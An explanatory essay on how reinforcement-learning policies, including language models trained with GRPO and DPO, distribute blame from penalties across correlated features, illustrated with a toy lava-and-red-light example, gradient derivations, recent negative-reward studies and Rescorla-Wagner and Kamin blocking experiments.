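# How policies trained with negative reward decide what to blame

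## What it means for a policy to blame a feature

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent observes part of its environment, takes an action and may then receive a reward, a number that scores what happened. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to increase the expected sum of rewards. Most training divides experience into episodes, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze. The essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* calls this a strong assumption because it treats the rewards of an episode as independent of everything outside it. The assumption fits board games better than the life of an animal.

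Designers use negative rewards to penalize collisions, wasted time or harmful text. The penalty is only a number, and it doesn't identify which action caused it or which aspect of the situation made that action bad. Training on the penalty still changes the policy, usually including how it behaves in situations the agent has never encountered.

A feature is any property of the situation that the policy can respond to, such as the position of an object, the colour of a lamp or a word in a request. A policy blames a feature if, after training with penalties, the presence of that feature makes the punished action less likely. Blame in this sense is a learned change in behaviour. It does not require a belief about what caused the penalty, so a policy with only two adjustable numbers can blame a red light.

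### Step credit and feature credit

Credit assignment is the problem of tracing an outcome, good or bad, back to its sources. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) dates the problem to 1961, when Marvin Minsky asked how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Of six later formulations quoted in the survey, five concern only actions or decisions, and one also assigns credit and blame to past states.

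Step credit is the division of a reward or penalty among the actions of an episode. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes the Atari game Skiing, where this division is hard. The agent receives a negative reward at every step, between −3 and −7 depending on the time elapsed. It receives a large reward only at the end of the run, and this reward grows with the number of flag pairs it has skied through. The final reward comes long after the turns that earned it, as one sum for all of them. Agents that learned from these rewards alone did worse than random play.

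Feature credit is how the change in behaviour caused by a penalty divides among the features of the situation. Even if we know which turn earned the penalty, the agent may then make that turn less often near trees, on blue snow, or late in the run, and the penalty alone does not determine which.

A similar distinction in the literature is easy to confuse with this one. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) separates temporal credit assignment, which identifies the step where an error occurred, from structural credit assignment, which follows paths inside the model. Its standard example of the structural kind is backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter of a network contributed to an error. Pignatelli and colleagues leave structural credit out of their survey. Structural credit assignment only assigns credit to parameters, and a list of changed parameters in a large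 network doesn't by itself describe what the agent will avoid. *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines credit assignment broadly, as turning feedback into improvements of a strategy. That definition covers all of these without distinguishing them, so it doesn't help someone find out why a trained agent refuses to enter a room.

Solving step credit does not solve feature credit, or vice versa. If an agent takes only one action per episode, that action must have earned the penalty, but it may still be unclear which feature was responsible. A designer may also know exactly which hazard incurs the penalty but not which of two hundred moves led the agent into it.

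### A passage with lava and a red light

Feature credit can be made exact in a very small case. Each episode is a single choice, in which an agent in front of a passage either enters it or goes round. Feature 1, x1, is 1 if the passage contains lava and 0 if it does not. Feature 2, x2, is 1 if a red light is on and 0 if it is off. Entering gives a reward of −1 if there is lava and 0.2 if there is none. Going round gives 0.

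The policy has two weights, θ1 for lava and θ2 for the light, and enters with probability

σ(θ1·x1 + θ2·x2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to one half, large negative numbers to nearly 0 and large positive numbers to nearly 1. Both weights start at 0, so the untrained agent enters every passage half the time. The formula has no constant term, so in a passage with neither lava nor light the probability of entering stays at one half whatever the weights are.

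Whoever built the training passages put a lit red light wherever they put lava, and nowhere else. Penalties for entering push the weights down, by a rule known as the policy gradient. Three possible end points, chosen by hand for illustration, look like this:

| Passage | Occurs in training | Reward for entering | Enters if θ1 = −4, θ2 = 0 | Enters if θ1 = 0, θ2 = −4 | Enters if θ1 = −2, θ2 = −2 |
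|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, light on | yes | −1 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| No lava, light off | yes | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lava, light off | no | −1 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.119 |
| No lava, light on | no | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.119 |

The three policies behave identically in training and earn the same rewards. When the light is broken, the policy that blames only the light walks into lava half the time and loses an average of 0.5 per passage, while the policy that blames lava loses 0.018. When the light is on over a safe floor, the light-blaming policy stays out and collects about 0.004 per passage, while the other collects 0.1. This second mistake is harder to notice because nobody gets hurt and the agent receives no further penalty.

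A policy assigns credit to features only because it shares weights across situations. A policy stored as a table, with a separate entry for each of the four passages, would lower its entry for "lava, light on" and raise the one for "no lava, light off", where the reward for entering is 0.2. The entries for the two passages that never occur in training would stay at one half. This policy would blame the combination of lava and light, so the agent would enter a passage with only one of them as often as before training. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) explains more generally that a table keeps every state separate, while a neural network can learn to ignore some variables, which also exposes it to misleading correlations. Tables are unworkable for images or text, where almost no situation occurs twice.

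### Causal and spurious features

A feature is causal if changing it alone changes whether the penalty occurs. It is spurious if it accompanies the penalty in training but does not cause it. Removing the lava but leaving the light on changes the reward for entering the passage from −1 to 0.2. Switching off the light but leaving the lava keeps the reward at −1. So the lava is causal and the light is spurious. This is a fact about the environment and doesn't depend on the policy's weights.

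Statisticians write this kind of change with the do-operator, which distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain it with a lawn sprinkler. If a farmer sees that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, that is evidence about the season, and so about rain, which also makes the pavement slippery. If the farmer sets the sprinkler to ten minutes, the season no longer affects the running time, so the running time is not evidence about the season or rain.

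Suppose that half of the training passages hold lava. The average reward for entering is −1 among passages with the light on and 0.2 among those with the light off. If someone instead sets the light by hand, without regard to the lava, then under do(x2 = 1) half of the lit passages hold lava, and the average reward for entering is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.4. Under do(x2 = 0) it is also −0.4. The difference in training therefore came entirely from the light's correlation with lava.

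The word "alone" is ambiguous when one feature acts through another. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sailors eating fruit, which protects them against scurvy only by raising their intake of vitamin C. Fruit is causal if vitamin C intake is allowed to change with it, but makes no difference if that intake is held fixed. Any claim that a feature is causal therefore has to state what is held fixed. In the lava passage neither feature acts on the other, so the result is the same either way.

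Relying on a spurious feature can work well. As long as the builders keep putting lights over lava, avoiding the light works as well as avoiding the lava, and the light may be easier to see. Suau and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts can save memory, computation and data. The shortcut causes problems when lights and lava no longer appear together.

### Why acting in the environment does not settle the matter

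An agent that learns by acting has some protection from such errors, because it experiments rather than only watching. Kaddour and colleagues say that, in short, reinforcement learning is already causal. The reason, according to Deng and colleagues, is that a policy intervenes on the action. It sets the action by its own rule, which can depend on the situation. They call this a soft intervention and write it as do(a ∼ π(·|s)), where π is the policy, s is the situation and a is the action. When the agent trains on data from its current policy, it can learn the total effect of its actions directly.

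But the agent varies its actions, not which features occur together. In a thousand episodes of the lava example, with lava in half of them, an untrained agent meets about 500 passages with both lava and light. It enters about 250 and goes around the rest, so comparing the rewards of −1 and 0 is a fair test of entering. The light never varies independently of the lava, so two rows of the table have no observations after a thousand episodes and will still have none after a million. Deng and colleagues warn of spurious correlation especially where an agent learns from recorded data or sees only part of the state. Here the agent gathers its own data and sees both features, but it still cannot separate their effects.

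Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, built eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks around this gap. In one of them, traffic is heavy by day and light by night. Brightness and traffic are correlated because both depend on human activity and the sun, which the agent can't observe, and the agent's actions don't affect that correlation. They trained agents with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that learns from the agent's own interaction, and then shifted the correlation. With scores scaled so that performance in the training environment is 1.00, the agents' scores fell to between 0.08 and 0.81. In the four tasks that pair a relevant feature with an irrelevant one, as with lava and light, the range was 0.16 to 0.63. The rewards in their formulation lie between 0 and 1, so these results are evidence about learning from positive reward. A lower score after the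 shift also doesn't show which feature the policy depended on.

In the video game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay, and Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation above 99% between the vertical positions of the two. The agent cannot break this link by moving its own paddle, because the opponent's program creates it. They trained agents whose decisions can be read as a tree of rules, and one tree used the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When they made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both these agents and ordinary neural networks dropped to the level of random play. The paddle may have been the more dependable guide because the ball flickers on the screen. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes the same case in causal terms: if the opponent starts to behave differently,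 an agent that follows its paddle will miss the ball, while one that follows the ball's position and speed will not. Because Pong's score counts both points won and points lost, the agents were trained on reward and penalty together, and the result does not isolate the effect of either.

An agent's own behaviour can also create a misleading correlation. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. Their main example is a maze with two goals, green and purple. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, earns +1 at the matching goal and −1 at the other, and loses 0.1 at every step. Once it has learned to take one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, its location reveals the colour, so the policy can ignore the signal. Under this policy, the reward at the green goal is always +1. But if the agent is placed there regardless of how it would have arrived, written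 do(location = green goal), the reward may be +1 or −1.

Suau and colleagues tested this with an icy patch that pushes the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy gradient method that uses only data from the current policy, got better on the ice early in training and then worse as they settled into their routes. A Deep Q-Network, which kept a large store of experience from earlier and more varied policies, continued to find the right goal. Its performance also declined when the store held only the latest 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000. The training signal included penalties, and no version of the experiment removed them to test whether the habit would form without them.

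Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, studies a similar failure in a corridor where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door and loses 0.01 reward per step. Because training always starts near the key, the agent learns to treat being near the door as a sign that it has the key, and when it starts beside the door, it walks up to it without the key. Suau finds that scoring actions against a baseline reduces this reliance. An agent that moved through the corridor at random would often reach the door without the key, so being near the door would no longer indicate having it. Random behaviour doesn't remove the link between red lights and lava in the lava passage, because an agent that chooses at random at every entrance still sees a red light over every pool of lava.

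## Working out what a penalty changes in the policy

The three lava policies in the table above earn the same rewards in training, so the rewards alone don't determine which one training produces. That depends on how each reward changes the weights. For policy gradient methods, including those now common for language models, one short formula gives the change.

### The policy gradient update

Training tries to increase the expected reward J. In a single situation s,

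J = Σ π(a|s) · r(a),

where the sum runs over the possible actions, π(a|s) is the probability of action a, and r(a) is its reward. The weights affect only the probabilities, so the gradient of J, meaning its slope with respect to each weight, is Σ r(a) · ∇π(a|s). An agent can't calculate this sum from experience, because it finds out only the reward of the action it took. But ∇π = π · ∇log π, and so

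∇J = Σ π(a|s) · r(a) · ∇log π(a|s).

This is an average over actions drawn from the policy itself, and each action the agent takes gives one unbiased sample of it. After each action, the training program therefore applies

Δθ = α · A · ∇log π(a|s).

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and A is the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline, if there is one. Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. In an episode with many actions, the program sums one such term for each action.

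The vector ∇log π(a|s) points in the direction that makes the action more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative advantage moves them in the opposite direction. Each weight moves in proportion to its effect on the action's probability, whether or not its feature was related to the reward.

### One punished entry

In the lava example, let p be the current probability of entering. The slope of log π for entering is (1 − p)·x1 with respect to θ1 and (1 − p)·x2 with respect to θ2. For going round, the slopes are −p·x1 and −p·x2.

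The untrained agent comes to a passage with lava and a red light, so p = 0.5 and x1 = x2 = 1. It enters and receives −1. With α = 1 and no baseline,

Δθ = 1 × (−1) × (1 − 0.5) × (1, 1) = (−0.5, −0.5).

The table shows the chance of entering each kind of passage after this penalty and after a second one in the same kind of passage.

| Passage | Before training | After one penalty | After two penalties |
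|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, light on | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Lava, light off | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| No lava, light on | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| No lava, light off | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A single penalty has made the agent less likely to enter a safe passage with a red light, even though it has never encountered that passage. The size of this side effect depends on shared features, because the penalty lowers the sum θ1·x1 + θ2·x2 by 0.5 for each active feature that a passage shares with the punished one. The sum falls by 1 for the punished passage itself, by 0.5 for a passage with one of its two features, and by 0 for a passage with neither. The two weights fall equally because both features have the value 1. If one feature had a larger value, its weight would fall more.

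The safe passages in training do not correct the blame on the light. They have neither lava nor light, so both slopes are 0, and the reward of 0.2 for entering changes neither weight.

The second penalty moves each weight by 0.73, more than the first did, because entering had become less likely, which made 1 − p larger. But the agent now enters less often. Averaged over both actions, the change per lava passage is −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 before training, −0.20 after one penalty and −0.07 after two. As the agent stops entering, it stops receiving penalties and the weights barely change.

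### When the sign of the reward makes no difference

Suppose the designer gives −1 for entering lava and 0 for going round, and the untrained agent enters half the time. Each weight then changes by −0.5 in half of the episodes and by 0 in the rest, for an average of −0.25. Now suppose the designer instead gives 0 for entering and +1 for going round. The slope for going round is −0.5, so each weight again changes by −0.5 in half of the episodes and by 0 in the rest, and the average is still −0.25.

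With two actions, the expected change in the weight of any active feature is

α · p(1 − p) · (reward for entering − reward for going round),

so only the difference between the rewards matters. A designer who never uses a negative number can produce the same avoidance of red lights as one who uses nothing else. For this reason, experiments with positive rewards, such as the driving tasks of Ding, Shi and colleagues, are relevant to blame at all.

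Subtracting a baseline also leaves the expected update unchanged. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove this in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. A baseline b contributes b · Σ π(a|s) · ∇log π(a|s) to the expected update, which equals b · Σ ∇π(a|s). The action probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0 and the baseline contributes nothing. The proof works for any baseline that doesn't depend on the action taken.

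Designers use baselines to reduce noise. In the penalty version of the lava passage, the average reward at the start is −0.5. With that average as the baseline, entering has an advantage of −0.5 and going round has an advantage of +0.5. Either action then changes each weight by −0.25, so every episode gives the average update. Going round has a reward of 0, but the update makes it more likely because 0 is above the average. Likewise, an action with a positive reward becomes less likely if the baseline is higher than that reward.

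The proof concerns the average update at one moment of training. A real run takes a finite number of noisy steps, so a baseline can still affect which policy it ends up with, as it did in Suau's corridor with the key and the door.

### Where the probability goes

If the agent can only enter or go round, any probability that entering loses goes to going round, but with more actions the lost probability has to be divided among the others. Suppose the agent can also wait, and that in some passage it enters with probability 0.6, goes round with 0.3 and waits with 0.1. Each action has its own adjustable score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

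If a is the action taken, the slope of log π(a) is 1 − π(a) with respect to its own logit and −π(b) with respect to the logit of any other action b. With α = 1, a penalty of −1 for entering therefore lowers the logit for entering by 0.4 and raises the logits for going round and waiting by 0.3 and 0.1. The table gives the resulting probabilities and those that two other single updates would produce.

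| Update | Enter | Go round | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| −1 for entering | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| −1 for waiting | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| +1 for waiting | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Of the 0.16 that entering loses, going round gains 0.14 and waiting gains 0.02. If waiting is the best choice, the penalty has hardly helped the agent find it, while a single reward for waiting would have tripled its probability. A penalty for entering is equivalent in expectation to a reward of +1 for both of the other actions. It contains no information about which of them is better, so the policy's existing preferences determine how the lost probability is divided. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule for language models, where a penalty raises the logits of the other possible words in proportion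 to their current probabilities.

Penalizing waiting also makes going round less likely, although nothing punished it, and entering gains all the probability that the other two lose. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Its analysis shows that a penalty always makes the most likely of the other outputs more likely, and finds that the rest lose more when the punished output was already improbable. The effect is not specific to language. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), Ren and Sutherland showed it in multiclass logistic regression, one of the simplest models that uses softmax.

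How often squeezing matters depends on where the punished examples come from. In this example, an agent that learns from its own actions waits in one episode out of ten, so it is rarely penalized for waiting. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward. A rejected answer can be one that the model would almost never write. Squeezing can still occur when a model learns from its own answers. *SPS* (2026) describes it in reinforcement learning with GRPO, where a few words already dominate the model's predictions and penalties on improbable words concentrate those predictions further.

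In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found both effects by varying the strength of penalties within wrong answers. They tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. Stronger penalties on the most probable fifth of the words raised entropy, and stronger penalties on the least probable fifth lowered it. The three-action example shows the same pattern, with an entropy of 0.90 before the update, 0.98 after the penalty for entering, and 0.69 after the penalty for waiting.

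### How GRPO spreads one penalty over an answer

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token is an action, and the situation is the question plus everything written so far. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which has the model write several answers to the same question and scores each one. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get that answer's advantage. In the basic version, every token in the answer receives this advantage.

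Mishra and colleagues prove that if the reward comes only at the end and all positions share one baseline, the calculation must be the same for every token in an answer. GRPO can therefore rank whole answers but not the steps inside them.

If 2 of the 8 answers in a group are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Rewards of +1 and −1 would produce the same advantages, because the normalisation removes the change in offset and scale.

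Suppose that a sound step, such as listing the prime numbers below 30, appears in all 6 wrong answers and in 1 right one. The other right answer takes a different route. The total push on the step is

6 × (−0.58) + 1 × 1.73 = −1.73.

The step becomes less likely because it usually appeared with mistakes, although it caused none of them. In general, the push on a step is the number of answers containing it, times the amount by which their average reward exceeds the group's, divided by the standard deviation. Here that is 7 × (1/7 − 1/4)/0.433, again −1.73. A step that appears in all 8 answers gets a push of 0, however many of them are wrong.

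The penalty for a wrong answer also depends on the other answers in the group. If only 1 of the 8 is right, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.38. If 7 are right, the one wrong answer gets −2.65. If all 8 are wrong, every advantage is 0, so none of them is penalized.

This calculation assumes that all answers have the same length. *PrAg-PO* (2026) notes that the original form of GRPO averages the loss within each answer, while most software libraries now average over all tokens in the group. The original form gives less weight to each token in a longer answer. If the wrong answers were twice as long as the right ones, each penalty on the shared step would have half the weight of the reward, and the total push on the step would be 0 instead of −1.73.

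The calculation also assumes that the step has the same gradient in every answer, but the step follows different text each time and has a different probability. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the push on the logit of a token with probability π as the advantage times (1 − π). With a total advantage of −1.73, a token that the model writes with probability 0.99 gets a push of −0.017, while one at 0.5 gets −0.87. Undeserved blame therefore has little effect on routine wording and much more on steps where the model was undecided. GRPO also clips large changes and often penalizes departures from an earlier version of the model. Zhu and colleagues argue that clipping limits the size of an update but does not change its direction, and that the penalty on departures is usually too small to matter in reasoning tasks.

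### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from penalties alone, even if a penalty can only move probability towards what the model already favours. They used mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, giving +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They then trained copies of a model on only the right answers, only the wrong answers, or both. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, and they trained it on the 7,500 problems of the MATH collection, with 8 answers to each problem.

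The table shows Pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right, on the MATH test problems and on AIME 2025, a much harder competition. Pass@1 reflects ordinary accuracy, and Pass@256 indicates how many problems the model can solve at all, given enough attempts.

| Training signal | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
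| No further training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Penalties alone raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did, and did not reduce the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. Rewards alone also raised accuracy, but with four or more attempts the model solved fewer MATH problems than before training. The AIME results for 256 attempts need more caution because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

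Their explanation follows from the redistribution rule. Each penalty takes probability away from a mistake and gives it to the alternatives that were already likely, which are often right in a model trained on a lot of mathematics. A second experiment fits this account, since it suggests that penalties are enough to bring out an ability the model already has. Qwen3-4B gets 94.5% of MATH problems right at the first attempt in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Training on wrong answers alone brought its score to 94.0%, while training on right answers alone did not improve it.

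Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison in December 2025 with three models and a different set of mathematics problems. For training on both kinds of answer they used DAPO, a modified version of GRPO. The results depended heavily on the model:

- On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either kind of answer alone increased the reward, but less than both together. Training on wrong answers alone only matched DAPO when the model had 32 attempts.
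- On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, either kind alone made the model worse.
- On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on right answers alone led the model to guess answers without working them out. Training on wrong answers alone made the reward fluctuate without lasting progress, and the model eventually produced garbled text.

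The garbled text results from applying the redistribution rule over hundreds of updates. Each penalty moves probability away from a likely token, and if nothing ever rewards a good alternative, some of that probability eventually reaches tokens that make no sense. Tang and colleagues conclude that the earlier result holds only for certain models. Zhu and colleagues had already limited their recommendation to models with strong prior knowledge, such as Qwen. The two experiments also used different training problems and different versions of the update, so the choice of model may not explain the whole disagreement.

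The two papers agree more closely about the best mixture, which in both gives rewards less weight than penalties. Zhu and colleagues got their best overall results by keeping penalties at full strength and multiplying the rewards for right answers by 0.1. Tang and colleagues tried several ratios on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that rewards at half the strength of penalties worked best. In their tests, the earlier 0.1 weighting beat plain GRPO by 2.0 to 2.8 points on average for each of the three models. However, Tang and colleagues chose the checkpoint for every method by its score on the test benchmarks, so all their scores are somewhat higher than they would be on new problems.

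He et al. studied where in a wrong answer penalties help. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, restricting updates to tokens with either above-average or below-average entropy, in either right or wrong answers. Penalties on high-entropy tokens, where the model was undecided between several continuations, worked about 1.5 times as fast as penalties on low-entropy tokens and gave higher average accuracy on AIME 2024. This agrees with the factor (1 − π), which makes updates small where the model is already nearly certain.

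All three experiments measured how accurate or varied the answers were. None tested which features of a wrong answer the model had learned to avoid, so a model could have improved on average while also learning to avoid some sound steps.

### When right answers lose probability

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of damage directly in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They had small language models write 8 answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they started from the original model, made a single GRPO update, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answers changed. Then they repeated the update with all negative advantages set to 0, so that only the right answers affected it.

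For many questions, an update that rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones barely raised the probability of the right answers. For a significant share of the questions given to a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it lowered that probability. Without the penalties, the probability rose much more, and several times as much for many of the worst-affected questions, so the penalties were cancelling part of the reward's effect.

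The worst cases were questions where an answer marked wrong was nearly right, or was correct but in the wrong format. One question was how many odd primes are below 30. The right answer is 9. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but left out 29 when picking out the odd ones, and arrived at 8. GRPO penalized the whole answer, including the correct list and plan.

Their analysis attributes the damage to overlap between answers. A penalty on a token in a wrong answer lowers the probability of a right answer more when the network's internal representations at those points are similar. The same happens on a small scale in the lava policy, where a penalty in one passage affects another in proportion to the features they share. They used this analysis to score each question. The 10 highest-scoring questions included 5 or 6 of the 10 whose right answers had gained least, compared with about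 2 for a random choice.

They also tested the explanation by removing the penalty from the tokens that the analysis had identified as responsible. The right answers then gained more probability on every question, and the improvement was larger than when they removed the penalty from the same number of random tokens. Many of the responsible tokens belonged to correct reasoning, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" in the example. Weakening the penalty on such tokens is one way to focus it on the steps that were wrong, and in full training runs, doing so raised average scores on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO.

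When Deng, Ren and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without any penalties, its average score was 39.8, compared with 41.1 for ordinary GRPO. For some questions, training with penalties made the right answers more likely than training with rewards alone did.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call tools, such as a search engine, while answering. The damage there is worse when wrong answers resemble right ones, and when the model assigned the wrong answers a low probability.

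*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) finds that plausible wrong answers are much more effective in training than other negative examples, and that models trained on them become better at telling right answers from plausible wrong ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning. A nearly correct answer isolates the mistake better than a mostly wrong one, because almost everything else in it is correct. But a penalty that falls equally on every token also punishes the correct parts.

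### Text that appeared only in punished examples

*Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tested whether a language model could learn a piece of text from examples that only taught it not to write that text. The concern was that if a company trained a model not to exploit a bug in its software by penalizing examples that contain the bug, the model might memorize the bug.

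Roger used random passwords of 16 tokens, drawn from an alphabet of 26. He first trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, to produce random passwords after the word "regular". Then he used DPO to make 2,560 particular passwords extremely unlikely after that word. The model could do this only by storing something about those passwords. In the last phase, he trained it to produce 95% of them after the word "reverse", while continuing to train it against them after "regular". He never trained it to produce the other 5%, or 128 passwords.

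After "reverse", the model gave the tokens of those 128 passwords a probability of about 4.3% per token, which is 13% higher than chance (1 in 26, or 3.8%). Over 16 tokens, this makes the model about seven times as likely as chance to guess a whole password, though the probability is still negligible. The effect appeared consistently over eight runs, and random passwords that never came up twice in training showed no increase.

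To get the effect, Roger had to use the two different prefix words and freeze half of the network during the DPO phase. Even then, it appeared only in some of the Pythia models, and only when the held-back passwords made up less than 25% of the total. He also trained with DPO and ordinary text prediction, not reinforcement learning. He expected long runs of reinforcement learning from human feedback to give the same result, but did not run them because memorizing the passwords that way would have taken far longer.

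## Predicting how correlated features share the blame

In the lava passage, the first penalty fell equally on the lava and the light. The split changes if the agent already avoids lava, or if one feature is stronger than the other. Psychologists studying how animals learn about shocks and food found a simple rule that covers many such cases.

### The delta rule

Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed a theory of how an animal learns that a signal, such as a tone, predicts an event, such as a shock. Braun (2020), in *Rescorla-Wagner rule*, a university lecture, puts the theory in vector form, with a prediction w·u and an error δ. In the notation of the lava example, the rule is

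Δw = α(r − w·x)x.

The vector x lists the features of the situation, r is the reward that follows, and w·x = w1·x1 + w2·x2 is the reward that the features together predict. The prediction error is r − w·x. Each update changes, in proportion to this error, the weight of every feature that is present, and leaves the weight of any feature with the value 0 unchanged.

The features compete because they share one error. *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals* (Pearce and Bouton, 2001) explains that earlier theories compared the outcome with what each signal predicted by itself. Under those theories, if two signals always came before the same shock, an animal would learn to predict the whole shock from each one.

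The weights w predict a reward, while the policy's weights θ set the probability of an action. Some agents, such as the Deep Q-Network, choose actions by their predicted rewards. When each episode has one choice and the prediction is linear, such an agent learns by the delta rule. Policy gradient methods divide the blame among features in a similar way, with some differences.

Suppose that lava and light always appear together, entering the lava always brings a reward of −1, both weights start at 0 and the learning rate α is 0.25. The first error is −1, so each weight falls to −0.25. Together the features then predict −0.5, so the next error is −0.5 and each weight falls to −0.375. The weights approach −0.5 each, where the error is 0. Either feature trained alone would have approached −1, and psychologists call this weaker learning about paired features overshadowing.

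Now suppose the agent meets lava without a light until w1 reaches −1, and then meets lava with the light. The lava already predicts the whole penalty, so the error is −1 − (−1) = 0, and the light's weight stays at 0 however many penalties follow, an effect called blocking. Blocking is only partial if the first phase ends early. With w1 at −0.8, the two features share the remaining −0.2 equally and end at (−0.9, −0.1). Blocking also fails if the penalty grows when the light appears. If the penalty goes from −1 to −4, the error is −3, and the weights end at (−2.5, −1.5).

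The rule can also give a feature a positive weight. If lava alone gives a reward of −1 and lava with a bridge over it gives 0, the weights settle at −1 for lava and +1 for the bridge. The bridge then raises the predicted reward wherever it appears, even beside a hazard it doesn't make safer. Pearce and Bouton describe the animal version, in which a signal that an expected shock won't come also suppresses the response to other signals of shock.

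### Kamin's experiments with shock

The main evidence for blocking came before the rule. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) trained hungry rats to press a bar for food. He then presented a noise, a light or both for three minutes at a time, followed by a half-second electric shock. Rats that expect a shock press less, so Kamin measured this expectation by dividing the presses during the signal by the total presses during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal had no effect, and a ratio near 0 means the rats almost stopped pressing.

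The table shows each group's median ratio from the first time the light was presented alone in the test. Each group had 8 to 20 rats, and the shock was 1 milliampere (mA) unless the table lists another value.

| Training before the test | Ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 times | 0.05 |
| Noise 16 times, then noise and light together 8 times | 0.45 |
| Noise 24 times, never the light | 0.44 |
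| Noise and light together 8 times, then noise 16 times | 0.25 |
| Noise 16 times at 1 mA, then both 8 times at 4 mA | 0.14 |
| Noise 8 times at 4 mA, then both 8 times at 4 mA | 0.36 |

Eight shocks, each following the noise and light together, were enough to make rats fear the light, unless they had already learned to fear the noise. Rats with that earlier training reacted to the light no more than rats that had never been shocked after seeing it. Making the shock stronger in the second phase largely removed this effect. The increase mattered, since rats that received the strong shock throughout still learned little about the light.

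Kamin first suspected that the trained rats did not notice the light, but his data ruled this out. When he first added the light, the median ratio of 153 rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15, before the shock could teach them anything about the light. He concluded that an animal forms a new association only if the shock surprises it. The prediction error is a numerical measure of that surprise.

The blocking was not quite complete. When Kamin later paired the light alone with shock, the blocked rats learned slightly faster than rats that had never seen the light, with median ratios of 0.28 and 0.38 respectively over four trials. A group that had seen the combined signal only once also scored 0.28, so the whole advantage came from the first combined trial.

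These rats received the shock whatever they did, and Kamin wrote that the experiments had no special relevance to punishment. The experiments show how an animal learns to predict a penalty, and it may learn to give up a punished action in a different way. But blocking also occurs when the outcome depends on the animal's own behaviour. *Unblocking in a runway discrimination problem produced by a surprising reduction* lists demonstrations of this in operant chambers and runways, and Kamin mentions very similar results from pigeons working for food.

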